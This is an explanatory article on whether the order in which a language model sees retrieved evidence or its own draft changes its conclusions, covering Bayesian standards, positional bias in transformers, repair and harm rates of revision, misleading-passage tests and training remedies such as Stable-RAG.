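# Does the order in which a language model sees evidence change its conclusions?

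## What order means for a language model, and when it should not matter

A large language model is a program that continues a given text. People use these models to answer questions, but what a model learns in training is incomplete and goes out of date. Many systems therefore search a collection of documents for relevant material and add it to the prompt, the text that the model continues. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A closed-book answer is one that the model gives without these documents.

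The designer of such a system must decide when the model sees the documents and in what sequence. In context-first prompting, as in standard RAG, the model sees the evidence before it answers. In a draft-first design, the model answers first, then the system retrieves evidence and the model keeps or revises its answer. An order effect is a difference in the conclusion caused only by the sequence in which the same evidence appears. The particular worry with drafts is anchoring, the pull of an earlier value, answer or document on a later judgment, beyond the information it carries. If a draft anchors the model strongly enough, the model will defend its first answer when it reviews the evidence, whether or not that answer was right.

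### How a draft becomes input

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026), in *Return or Revise?*, write the probability of the token at position t in an answer as

p(aₜ | a₍<t₎, x)

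where x is the prompt and a₍<t₎ stands for all the answer tokens before it. Nothing in that expression separates text the model wrote from text somebody supplied. Once a draft exists, it conditions every later token, just as a retrieved document does. If a model opens with a name and then gives reasons, the reasons come from a calculation that already includes the name. The dependence also runs one way only. Evidence that arrives after the draft cannot change how the model produced the draft, only what the model writes next.

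Chat products divide this running text into messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's output, and tool messages hold the output of programs such as a search engine. When the assistant calls a tool, the application appends the result to the conversation and runs the model again. A draft-first design can be a single growing transcript that contains the user's question, the assistant's draft, search results from a tool, and the assistant's final answer, in that order.

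A message's role determines which instructions take priority. Under OpenAI's scheme, instructions inside assistant and tool messages have no authority by default. This rule doesn't specify how much weight a model should give an earlier answer as evidence. Developers can also send "assistant" messages that the model never generated, so an experimenter can insert a wrong answer and observe how the model responds.

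### The two arrangements on one question

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues tested both arrangements on the same questions and retrieved passages. One question was "Who was the second wife of Henry VIII?"

| Step | Context-first | Draft-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system searches for passages | The model answers from the question alone: Anne Boleyn |
| 2 | The prompt holds the question and five passages | The system searches for passages |
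| 3 | The model writes its only answer | The prompt holds the question, the candidate answer "Anne Boleyn" and five passages |
| 4 | | The model keeps or replaces the candidate |

The last step of the draft-first column is reconciliation, in which the model compares the draft with the evidence. Here the model wrongly switched from Anne Boleyn to Anne of Cleves, even though the top passage supported the draft. That passage described a film about Henry and mentioned the execution of "his second wife, Anne Boleyn" before moving on to Jane Seymour and Anne of Cleves. On another question, who wrote the song *Going to Kansas City*, the draft was Charlie Christian, the top passage credited Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller, and the model correctly adopted their names.

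The two prompts differ in more than the draft. The context-first prompt instructs the model to treat the evidence as authoritative when it clearly answers the question. The revision prompt instructs it to keep the candidate exactly as written if the evidence is insufficient, irrelevant, ambiguous or conflicting, and to replace it only when the evidence clearly supports something else. This instruction favours the draft, so reluctance to revise under this prompt would not by itself show anchoring. The draft also appears within a single user message, labelled as a candidate answer, rather than in an assistant message, so the model has no sign that it wrote the draft.

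Only one of the two prompts contains the draft, so a difference between the two arrangements is not purely an order effect. The draft came from the same model and the same question, so it adds no outside fact. An ideal reasoner with unlimited time to think would reach the same conclusion with or without it. A real model may benefit from work already done, as a person does from scratch paper, but it may also fail to move past its first idea. Experiments that compare the two arrangements need to separate these two effects.

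### Bayes' rule as the standard

To call an order effect an error, we need a standard for what the model should have concluded. Bayes' rule, the probability formula for updating a belief on new evidence, provides that standard. The new odds on a claim equal the odds before the new document multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the document is if the claim is true than if it is false.

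Suppose a claim starts at even odds, 1 to 1. One document favours it 4 to 1 and another opposes it 2 to 1, so the Bayes factors are 4 and ½.

| Order | Start | After the first document | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, then opposing | 1 to 1 (50%) | 4 to 1 (80%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |
| Opposing, then favourable | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 2 (33%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |

The halfway beliefs are 47 points apart and the final ones are identical, because 4 × ½ equals ½ × 4.

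Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measure the weight of each piece of evidence by how much it changes the log odds, in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor). The favourable document is worth about +6 decibans and the opposing one about −3, so the total is about +3 in either order. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), which describes a memory that tracks the reliability of an agent's sources, proves the same property for its own statistical model. The observations affect the final belief only through sums, which are the same in any order.

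Real documents are rarely independent, so the weight of one can depend on which others came before it. The weight of the whole set still does not depend on order. If one article merely copies another, for example, counting 4 to 1 twice would be a mistake. Whichever is read first gets the full factor of 4 and the other gets a factor of 1, so the total is 4 to 1 in either order.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one number, *a*, to describe how a model can depart from this. The number represents how the model's existing leaning interacts with new evidence. In effect, each new document first multiplies the accumulated log-odds by 1 + *a* and then adds its own weight. When *a* is zero, the evidence simply adds up. A positive *a* gives extra weight to earlier evidence (primacy), and a negative *a* gives extra weight to later evidence (recency). With *a* set to −0.2 for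 illustration, the two documents above would leave the model at about 60% if the opposing one came last and about 70% if the favourable one did.

Some trained language models can meet this standard. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tested models trained to match the recommendations of a Bayesian assistant. In one test set, the evidence from the first four rounds of interaction was shuffled, and the trained models' behaviour did not depend on the order. Passing such a test is only a minimum requirement, because a model that ignored every document would also pass. Other checks are therefore needed too, such as the martingale property, which requires that a reasoner should not be able to predict which way its own belief will move.

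### When position carries information

Bayes' rule requires the same answer only for the same evidence, and sometimes the order is part of the evidence. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, takes its input as a sequence, so even an unordered set of documents must be given to it in some order. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) calls an ordering task-preserving if it leaves all the information relevant to the task unchanged. If rearranging the evidence changes the right answer or the meaning of the task, the model's answer no longer has to stay the same.

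Search results are the most common case where order carries information. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues number their passages in rank order, so passage 1 is the one the search system ranked as the best fit for the question. A model that leans towards passage 1 may be making sensible use of that ranking. Order can also show which report is newer. If Monday's bulletin gives twelve casualties and Wednesday's gives fifteen, the later figure should normally replace the earlier one. If the bulletins have no dates, their order may be the only clue to which is newer. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction likewise supersedes a conflicting earlier one at the same level of authority.

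An experimenter can often remove the ambiguity by labeling the documents with the information their order would convey. If each bulletin carries its date and each passage its original rank, reordering them loses no information, so the answer should not change. Without such labels, some sensitivity to order is arguably reasonable, because people tend to put important things first. That justification no longer applies if the experimenter states in the prompt that the order is random.

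In other cases, the order changes which evidence the model has. OpenAI says ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long for the model, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts. A research agent's first search result may shape its second query. If two runs end with different documents, different conclusions do not show an order effect in the strict sense.

### Counting repairs and harms

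For a draft-first design, the practical question is whether more answers are right after revision than before. The draft and the revision can each be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Revision right | Revision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft right** | Preserved | Harm |
| **Draft wrong** | Repair | Unrecovered |

The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong drafts that revision corrects, as in the Kansas City case. The harm rate, h, is the share of right drafts that revision makes wrong, as in the Anne Boleyn case. Some studies, including *Return or Revise?*, report both as shares of all drafts, so their figures are not directly comparable with r and h.

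Overall accuracy can hide how often revision repairs wrong answers and how often it damages right ones. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues imagine two systems that each gain 3 points from revision. One repairs 3% of all drafts and damages none, while the other repairs 13% and damages 10%. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) reports a similar result on a small scale. In its main pilot, one form of review repaired five wrong answers, while a narrower form repaired one and harmed no right answers. The final scores differed by at most one question.

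If p is the share of drafts that are right, accuracy after revising everything is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

The first term counts right drafts that survive, and the second counts wrong drafts that revision repairs. Subtracting the original accuracy p leaves the change:

(1 − p)r − ph

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even draft accuracy:

p = r / (r + h)

Revising every answer raises accuracy if the initial accuracy is below the break-even point, and lowers it if the initial accuracy is above that point. If revision corrects 25% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right answers wrong, the break-even point is about 71%.

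| Draft accuracy | Accuracy after revising everything | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | +7.5 |
| 60% | 64% | +4 |
| 80% | 77% | −3 |
| 95% | 86.75% | −8.25 |

In the last two rows, revision lowers accuracy even though it is two and a half times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, attributes this to base rates, because a strong model has many right answers to spoil and few wrong ones to fix. At 95% draft accuracy, there are nineteen right drafts for every wrong one, so revising every draft raises accuracy only if the repair rate is more than nineteen times the harm rate.

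Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, reach the same threshold using the miss rate, the share of required facts that a draft gets wrong or leaves out. Revision is worthwhile when the miss rate is at least h / (r + h). Their system estimates each draft's miss rate and leaves the draft alone if the estimate falls below the threshold. Break-even accuracy is the limit for revising every draft, so a system whose accuracy is above it may still gain by revising only its weak drafts, if it can identify them.

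The formula only counts outcomes and does not explain why a model keeps or drops an answer. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) says of an equivalent condition that "by itself [it] can feel tautological". Even for a single model, the two rates vary with the prompt, the evidence and the questions. A stronger model's remaining errors are probably harder to repair, so rates measured on a weak model may not carry over. Both rates are needed because a revision step that always defended the draft would have a harm rate of zero, which could look like good judgment, but its repair rate would also be zero.

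Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if the two rates stay constant from round to round, repeated revision makes accuracy converge on the break-even point, r / (r + h), wherever it began. With the rates in the table, accuracy that starts at 60% rises to 64% and then 66.6%, while accuracy that starts at 80% falls to 77% and then 75%. In their experiments with several models and datasets, accuracy closely followed the predicted curves over five rounds of revision. But each round gave the model only its latest answer. An ordinary chat transcript keeps every earlier answer in view, so the rates may well change as answers accumulate.

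## Evidence first: how a document's position changes the answer

In context-first prompting, a search system settles which documents the model reads, and in what order, before the model writes a word.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, used a fairly typical pipeline. A retriever scores every passage in a collection against the question. One of their two retrievers, BM25, scores the words that the question and a passage share. The other turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and looks for passages whose embeddings are close to the question's. A slower model, the re-ranker, then re-sorts the top 25 results. The system keeps the top five or ten; longer lists would mostly have added irrelevant passages. It pastes the passages it keeps into a template with the question, and the language model writes its answer from the whole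 prompt.

If the chosen template lists the search results in rank order and puts the question after them, the highest-ranked passage is furthest from the question.

Position can affect the answer even before there is a prompt, because a retriever may favor passages that hold the answer in their first line or their last. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compares four versions of one small embedding retriever that differ in their training, and keeps the answering model, prompt and document order fixed. The bias from training carried through to the final answers, so accuracy depended on where in the passage the answer sat. Balanced training removed most of that dependence. When the system kept one passage, an index of the dependence was 0.448 for the worst skewed version and 0.104 for the balanced one. When it kept five, the figures were 0.335 and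 0.055.

### Why position can matter inside a transformer

The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens. For token i the result is a weighted average:

αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

Here vⱼ is the information that token j supplies. The weights α add up to 1, and the model recomputes them for every text. The sum stops at token i, so a token can't draw on anything that comes after it. This restriction is called causal attention.

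The vectors for the fifth document can therefore reflect the first four documents, but not the other way around. If the question comes last, the model processes every document without it. Swapping two documents changes the calculation even if the model gives no part of the prompt extra weight.

Causal attention also gives early tokens more routes to the answer because, as *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) explains, more later tokens attend to them. In a toy case with three tokens, each token divides its attention equally among itself and its predecessors. After one layer, the last token's vector is an equal mix of all three. After two layers, it is 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third, because the second and third vectors already contained shares of the first. Real models learn unequal weights and carry each token's own vector forward between layers,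 so the percentages only illustrate the direction of the effect. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives the same tendency for deep networks in general. Trained models also put a disproportionate share of attention on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, even when those tokens mean little. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) lists attention sinks among the proposed contributors to position bias.

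Position encoding, which gives the model information about where each token stands, has the opposite effect. In the common rotary scheme, the attention score between two tokens tends to fall as the distance between them grows. This favours documents near the end of the prompt, where the model starts to write. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, this decay only partly offsets the growing influence of early tokens over many layers. Together the two tendencies could favour documents at the start and end of the prompt over those in the middle.

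In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) tested part of this explanation by comparing transformers with state-space models, which carry earlier text forward in a running summary and have no attention. For each of 800 questions, they varied the position of the document containing the answer among the same nine other documents. With that document at the start rather than in the middle, accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher in the transformer but 0.1 and 1.8 points lower in the two state-space models. All three models gained between 7.5 and 10.5 points when the document moved from the middle to the end. The result fits the idea that causal attention produces the advantage at the beginning, but the models also differed in other ways. In a closer comparison, the advantage at the beginning was 1.9 points larger in a state-space model with some attention layers than in a matched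 model without them (95% interval −0.6 to 4.4).

Prompt layout mattered about as much as architecture. On 200 questions, Behera and colleagues put the question both before and after the documents, and a state-space model's advantage for documents at the beginning rose from zero to 10.3 points. When the question came only before the documents, the advantage for documents at the end fell from 7 points to 1, so some of the benefit of coming last seems to come from being next to the question. A different template cut the transformer's advantage for documents at the beginning from 7 points to half a point.

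Training data are the third possible cause, but there is little direct evidence of their effect on models that answer questions. Behera and colleagues compared two versions of one state-space model, each trained on a different general text collection. Overall accuracy differed, but there was no detectable change in the shape of the curve. Both collections were broad, so they may have been too alike to show an effect. Training data had a large effect in the retriever experiment above, which used deliberately skewed training.

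### Lost in the middle, then and now

The U-shaped accuracy curve became widely known through *Lost in the Middle*, which Nelson Liu and colleagues released in 2023. According to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), models including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3 were most accurate when the relevant document came at the very beginning or end of the prompt, and markedly less accurate when it came in between. Models built for long prompts showed the same pattern. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, by Xinyun Chen and colleagues (2024), describes a related problem with logical premises. Models did best when the premises came in the order the proof used them, and shuffling them could lower accuracy by more than 30%.

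Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the document test on newer models. They gave each model 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and placed that document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. The table shows accuracy at the best position minus accuracy at the worst, in percentage points, for models answering without extended reasoning.

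| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In English, the gap between the best and worst scores shrinks to two or three points for the larger models. Even that may overstate the bias. The gap can never be negative, so chance alone produces one, and with 500 questions per language, two points is only ten questions. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gaps of around six points in Arabic.

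In these tests, position had almost no effect on "thinking" models, which write out a long line of reasoning before they answer. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, a milder version of the same remedy, helped on multiple-choice questions where the researchers moved the right answer between options A and D. The gap between positions fell from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues describe extended reasoning as a general remedy, but one that takes more computing because the model must generate the extra text.

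### The same finding at positions 1, 4, 7 and 10

A document can change a model's belief without changing its answer, so accuracy can miss the effect. Igoe and colleagues measured the belief itself by asking models for the probability that a biological hypothesis is true, given short records of earlier experiments. The hypotheses concern drugs that change gene activity in cancer cells, genes that cancer cells depend on, and genetic variants linked to traits. For each hypothesis, the researchers tested one compelling, supportive record in first, fourth, seventh and tenth place in a list of ten. Neutral records filled the other nine places, always in the same order. A model that ignored order would state the same probability all four times.

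The first-position bias is the model's stated belief when the record comes first, minus its average stated belief when the record is in one of the three later positions. It is measured in decibans, the logarithmic unit introduced earlier with Bayes' rule. An increase of one deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. The last column shows how much each bias would move a belief that starts at 50%.

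| Model | First-position bias (decibans) | 95% interval | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 (classifier) | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
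| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

The researchers made the Ibis0 family of models by training a Qwen3 model further on questions of this kind. The classifier version outputs only a probability, with no text. It had the most accurate forecasts of any model in the study but also the largest order bias, so good average accuracy does not guarantee consistency.

These effects are small. The largest bias in the table is about a sixth of the weight of the 4-to-1 document in the earlier example. For the two commercial models, both run at high reasoning effort, the bias is indistinguishable from zero or slightly favours later evidence. Every model in the study had a bigger problem with opposing evidence than with order. When Igoe and colleagues paired a supportive record with its mirror image, the combined effect differed from the sum of their separate effects by 0.26 decibans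 for GPT-5.6-Sol, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning.

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, lowered the first-position bias by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and by 0.45 in Ibis0. The interval for the Qwen3 change, −0.96 to −0.01, barely excludes zero, while the Ibis0 interval is much narrower. In Ibis0, the trace reversed the bias into a slight preference for later evidence.

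The researchers point out that the probe's statistic averages the last place with two middle ones, so it understates the effect of position when the record has extra influence at both ends. For Ibis0 without reasoning, for example, the record had as much extra influence in last place as in first.

### When the other passages compete

In most of these tests, one document matters and the rest are filler. Real search results also include distracting passages, which seem relevant but do not contain the answer, and Cuconasu and colleagues argue that this is why the effect largely disappears in practice. They gave each passage to a model, told it to decline if the answer was not there, and recorded the probability that it answered anyway. They called a passage a hard distractor if that probability was above 0.8. More than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten results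 from the embedding retriever, and the better retrieval pipelines returned more distracting passages.

With four weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the familiar curve. Its accuracy was 80.8% when the relevant passage came first of five, about 79% when it came second or third, and 82.7% when it came last. Hard distractors also had more influence at the edges, where they misled the model 36% to 44% of the time, than in the middle, where they did so 28% to 34% of the time. An influential position strengthens the effect of any passage placed there, helpful or misleading, and a good search engine ranks the best passages and the most misleading ones close together at the top of its list.

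The researchers then arranged the top five passages from a real search in several orders, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the positions that most influenced the model.

| Model | Rank order | Reverse order | Random order | Best passages in best positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.6% |
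| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% |

No arrangement, including those designed to place documents strategically, differed significantly from a random one. The 2.5-point deficit of plain rank order in the Qwen row might still matter to someone running that system.

Individual answers can still change when average accuracy holds steady, because the answers that become wrong are offset by others that become right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, ran models of about 8 billion parameters on all 120 possible orders of five retrieved documents. For many questions the answer changed with the order. This could happen in prompts of under 1,000 tokens, even when the document with the answer stayed in first place and only the other four moved. Order therefore matters little to a company that cares about its overall error rate, but a person with a single question may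 get a different answer because two irrelevant passages changed places.

### When the documents disagree

Contested questions pose a different problem because the relevant documents disagree. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with about nine web passages for each. Naphade gave four models all the passages for each question, and their answers matched the majority of the passages 68% to 73% of the time. Matching the majority is not in itself a fault, since a majority of independent sources is evidence.

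Naphade gave the models up to ten passages that opposed their closed-book answer. The passages were either distinct or rewordings of a single passage. The rewordings swayed the models at least as much as the distinct passages did, even though they added no independent support.

| Model | Changed its answer, distinct passages | Changed its answer, one passage reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
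| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |

In effect, these models were counting the same evidence several times. Distinct passages changed more answers than rewordings when there were only one or two passages, but rewordings overtook them as the list grew. When the prompt already contained one passage for each side, repetition had much less effect in Llama-3.1-70B, though this drop was less consistent in the smaller models.

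Order had a smaller effect. Naphade gave the models one passage for each side and swapped their order. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its closed-book answer (the one it gave without any passages) when the passage supporting that answer came first.

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) found the opposite, that later evidence generally had more influence. They gave seven open models, of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, a series of 16 readings and a verbal summary that pointed to opposite predictions, and asked whether the next reading would be high or low. The order mattered most when the prompt set the readings against a wrong forecast from an outside tool. Several models scored close to zero when the forecast came after the readings, although they did very well on the readings alone. Accuracy rose substantially when the readings came last.

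The experiments used different materials, models and methods, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they show that neither the first nor the last document always has the most influence. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) likewise concludes from its review of earlier work that the direction and size of the bias vary with the model, the prompt length and the task.

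Naphade also tested chain-of-thought, the practice of asking a model to reason step by step. It shifted the average probability of a "yes" by less than half a percentage point, and Naphade concludes that the reasoning mostly rationalizes a settled answer. The models had given an initial response before the prompt asked them to reason about the evidence. Igoe and colleagues had their models reason before stating any probability, and the order bias changed. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that timing is the reason, but the pattern is what one would expect if reasoning helps before a model has settled on an answer and does little afterwards.

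The models were also poor at identifying which documents most influenced their decisions. When asked which document's removal would change the decision most, Llama-3.1-70B gave the right answer for 26% of 200 questions. Picking one of the nine documents at random would be right about 11% of the time.

### When the document is wrong

The other weakness of reading first, which has little to do with order, is that a model may repeat a wrong answer from a coherent passage even when it would have answered correctly without the passage. Because the model didn't give an answer before reading, nobody can see that the passage changed its answer.

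Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *RAG-Stress*. They first asked the model each question without any passages and noted which answers were right. Then they took a passage that supports the right answer and edited one statement so that it supports a specific wrong answer of the same type, such as another city or film. The misleading rate is the share of initially correct answers that changed to the planted one when the model was given the edited passage. It resembles a harm rate, except that the model never sees its earlier answer and other kinds of error do not count.

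The researchers varied the instruction given to the model and the position of the edited statement, which they placed at the beginning, middle or end of its passage. The "Strict" instruction told the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even if they appear mistaken. The "Soft" instruction told it to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflict with well-known facts. The table gives the average misleading rates on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

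| Systems | Instruction | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 commercial-scale models | Strict | 20.3% | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| | Soft | 8.6% | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| 4 open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) | Strict | 34.5% | 34.1% | 42.5% |
| | Soft | 22.9% | 22.5% | 28.1% |
| 4 models trained as search agents | Strict | 47.7% | 44.2% | 52.2% |
| | Soft | 36.9% | 35.7% | 40.1% |

The Strict instruction raised the misleading rate for every system, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points across three question sets. GPT-5.6 adopted the planted answer about 20% of the time under Strict and 8% under Soft. The gap was similar on medical exam questions in English and Chinese.

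Placement had a smaller effect. On average, the end of the passage was the most influential place and the middle the least, though individual models varied. In a paired check with 300 questions, the end scored about 10 points higher than the middle under the Strict instruction for both models, while under Soft the difference could have been chance. These results come from moving a sentence within one passage, so they don't show whether document order matters. A separate experiment moved the whole edited passage. Under Strict, Qwen3-8B adopted the planted answer 11.6 points more often when that passage was in the last slot than when it was in the first. For Llama-3-8B the difference was 3.8 points, with an interval that just includes zero.

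A model with good judgment can still have a high misleading rate. Under Strict, the model is following instructions. Even under Soft, deferring to a passage can be the better policy. Suppose a model is right on its own 80% of the time and retrieved passages are right 95% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the passage is right almost five times as often as the model. The test includes only cases in which the passage is wrong, so it counts the errors that deference causes but not those it prevents.

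The separate experiment measured both, with 500 questions.

| | Llama-3-8B, Soft | Llama-3-8B, Strict | Qwen3-8B, Soft | Qwen3-8B, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book answers replaced after an edited passage | 50.5% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 63.8% |
| Wrong closed-book answers corrected after a true passage | 72.4% | 70.4% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

In this test, telling the models to trust the documents increased the damage from false passages and did not measurably increase the corrections from true ones. Zhou and colleagues caution that the second result does not prove the effect is zero, but both models already corrected more than 70% of their errors when free to rely on their own knowledge. The rates depend heavily on how the researchers built the prompts. Under Soft, Llama-3-8B adopted 50.5% of the planted answers in this test and less than a third in the main test.

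### Shuffling, pooling and training

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the documents. In the experiments of Cuconasu and colleagues, a random order did as well as any other. Shuffling prevents one source from always getting the best position, but it doesn't make any single answer more reliable, because each user still gets one random order. Naphade also recommends shuffling, along with removing duplicate passages, which addresses the larger bias in that study.

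A more thorough approach runs the model on several orders and pools the results, but five documents have 120 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. *Stable-RAG* therefore does most of the computation during training. For each training question, the model processes all 120 orders. An algorithm groups the model's internal states from just before it answers, since orders that lead to the same answer tend to produce similar states, and the model writes out one answer per group. Zhang and colleagues use these answers to build pairs of a better and a worse response, and train the model to favour the better one.

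| Average accuracy over three question sets | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| Strongest earlier method tested | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| *Stable-RAG*, lower-scoring variant | 52.3% | 50.3% |
| *Stable-RAG*, higher-scoring variant | 52.9% | 51.1% |

One of the two variants generates all 120 answers for each training question, and the other generates only the representatives. They score within a point of each other, so generating only the representatives loses little, if anything. The gains over standard RAG are worthwhile, but they don't come only from consistency. The same training also teaches the model to say "I don't know" when no document contains the answer, and to give the right answer where every order had produced a wrong one. Either change could raise accuracy without making the model less sensitive to order. *ReFilter* (2026) instead adds a component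 that weights retrieved text by relevance, and it loses less accuracy than standard RAG when the passages are shuffled.

It is also possible to penalize order effects directly. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models on synthetic reports whose correct probabilities they could calculate exactly. Part of the training penalty grows with

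z(A, B) − z(B, A)

where z is the model's log odds of answering "yes" and A and B are two new pieces of evidence. The penalty is zero only when both orders give the same belief. Other terms penalize a model that changes its belief when a report merely repeats an earlier one, or that moves by the wrong amount when the evidence is new.

The error in the models' response to new evidence was 41% to 44% lower than with ordinary training on the same material, and the drift in their beliefs after eight repetitions of old evidence was about 90% lower. The drawbacks were modest. The models saw 13 versions of each training case instead of the 7 used in ordinary training, and their predictions on individual cases became very slightly worse, well within the limit Huang and colleagues had set in advance. These figures are for the whole training method, and no result isolates the effect of the order term.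 The prompts also explicitly identified copied reports, which search results seldom do.

Training can reduce the bias without targeting order. Igoe and colleagues rewarded Ibis0 only for accurate probabilities, but the first-position bias of the version without reasoning still fell to 0.18 decibans, from 0.69 in Qwen3. The classifier, trained on the same questions with a similar objective, had a bias of 1.01 decibans, so a reduction can't be assumed without testing for it.

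## Evidence in steps: conversations and searches

In the experiments above, the model usually had all the documents in its prompt before it started answering. In a conversation or a search, evidence arrives over several turns and the model usually writes something after each one, so it may commit to an answer before seeing most of the evidence. In a search, the model also bases its next query on what it has found, so an early impression can determine which documents it sees.

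### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known psychological account of beliefs that form in steps is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. They developed it to describe people. In the notation of *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), the rule is

Cₖ = Cₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(eₖ) − R]

Here Cₖ is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, after the k-th piece of evidence. The term s(eₖ) is how strong that piece seems when judged on its own, R is the reference point for comparison, and wₖ is how far the person adjusts.

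Hogarth and Einhorn use the adding version of the model when people evaluate a single claim, such as whether a defendant is guilty. They set R to zero and let s run from −1 to +1. The weight is then the room left for the belief to move, which is 1 − Cₖ₋₁ for supporting evidence and Cₖ₋₁ for opposing evidence. In the averaging version, which suits estimates of a quantity, people compare each piece of evidence with their current belief instead of with zero.

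Suppose a belief starts at 50%, and one piece of evidence supports it with strength +0.4 while another opposes it with strength −0.4. In the adding version, the final belief depends on which piece comes first.

| Order | Start | After the first piece | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, then opposing | 50% | 70% | 42% |
| Opposing, then supporting | 50% | 30% | 58% |

The later piece has more influence because the earlier one moved the belief in the opposite direction, leaving more room to move it back. The gap between the two orders is the product of the two strengths (0.4 × 0.4, or 16 points), whatever the starting belief. Order makes no difference when both pieces point the same way, so this version predicts order effects only when the evidence is mixed.

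As Qiao and Lagnado (2025) explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Hogarth and Einhorn also expected people doing short, simple tasks to favour later evidence if they judged after every item and earlier evidence if they judged once at the end. In complex tasks, they expected people to favour later evidence either way, because updating as they went along would save effort.

Qiao and Lagnado had 159 people read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence from a criminal case. Those who judged after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Those who judged only after each block of four showed no detectable order effect, contrary to the prediction for complex tasks. The step-by-step group's updates broadly followed Bayes' rule, given their own ratings of how strong each piece was. This suggests that the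 order changed how strong the evidence seemed, not how people combined it.

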